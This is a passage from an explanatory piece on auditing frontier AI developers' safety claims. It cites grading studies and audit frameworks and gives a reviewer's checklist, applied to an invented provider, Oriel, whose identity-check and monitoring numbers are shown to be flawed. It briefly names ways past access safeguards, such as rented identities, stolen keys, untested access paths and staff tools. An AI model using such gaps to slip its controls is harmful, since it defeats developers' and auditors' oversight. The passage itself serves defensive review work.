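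Some of the grades involve judgement, and rankings change with the criteria. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in the study, while another grader, AI Lab Watch, gave them 5% and 20%. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped G42 write the framework that came third overall. The study also graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

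Someone has to look inside companies to find out what they actually do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims. It defines four assurance levels, ranging from a time-limited audit to continuous checking designed to withstand deception by the developer. Even at the lowest level, an auditor could ask for the results of Tarn's sign-up tests and repeat a few of them.

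But auditors need access too, and the reported misuse of Mythos Preview involved someone with permission to evaluate models. Auditors' accounts therefore belong in the path inventory with everyone else's. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) drew on 39 experts, with funding from Google, to work out how outside auditors can get access securely.

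### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer who has only an afternoon can look for five common faults.

| Fault | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| A missing path | The inventory of paths, and a comparison of token counts |
| An untested assumption | The test that would have failed if the assumption were false |
| Layers treated as independent | The later layer's results on cases that got past the earlier one |
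| Policy text offered as evidence | Logs, samples of files or drill results |
| No trigger for review | An expiry date, and a list of events that reopen the analysis |

It makes sense to start with the paths, since a missing one can make every other number irrelevant. Now take this short analysis by an invented provider, Oriel:

> Only verified customers can reach the model. Every customer passes an identity check before we issue a key, and our security policy forbids customers from sharing keys. The identity check stops 95% of prohibited applicants, and monitoring catches 90% of the rest, so only 0.5% get through. In March, 100 test applications with false details all failed.

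The analysis covers customers who sign up with Oriel directly, but doesn't mention cloud platforms, contractors or Oriel's own staff. If even one employee uses the model, the claim is false, because employees aren't customers. Oriel also assumes that the person who passed the check is the one sending the requests. The tests couldn't check this assumption, because all 100 applications stopped at the sign-up page.

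Oriel multiplied 5% by 10% to get 0.5%, which treats the two layers as independent. It offers no evidence for this, and someone with a rented identity may use the model much as an honest customer would. Oriel could stage misuse on accounts that have already passed the check and count how many the monitoring finds.

Oriel's numbers are also inconsistent. If the check let through 5% of prohibited applicants, the chance that it would reject all 100 test applicants is about 0.6%. Either the test applicants were easier to spot than real ones, or the 95% figure is wrong.

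The sentence about sharing keys states a rule and doesn't show whether customers follow it. Similarly, the existence of a control doesn't prove that it works. Ansari found commercial technology in production for fifteen of the twenty governance mechanisms in the taxonomy, but warned that this readiness assumes the deployer cooperates and the user has low to medium capability.

Finally, the analysis includes no criteria for when the March result stops being valid. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists events that should prompt a new evaluation, such as a new fine-tuning service, new agent software, or newly discovered ways around safeguards. Oriel should add to this list a new access path, a change of identity-check supplier, and a sharp fall in the price of rented accounts.

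Two reviewers should go through the checklist separately and then compare notes, because some of these judgements are close. For the seven ratings that a second rater checked, Ansari reported an agreement score of 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. With so few items, the reviewers will learn more from discussing their disagreements than from calculating a score.

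A version of Oriel's analysis that could pass this review would claim much less:

> In March, none of 100 test applicants with false details got an account through our website. We have not tested rented identities, stolen keys, the cloud platform or staff tools. This result expires in September, or earlier if we add another way to get access or change our identity supplier.
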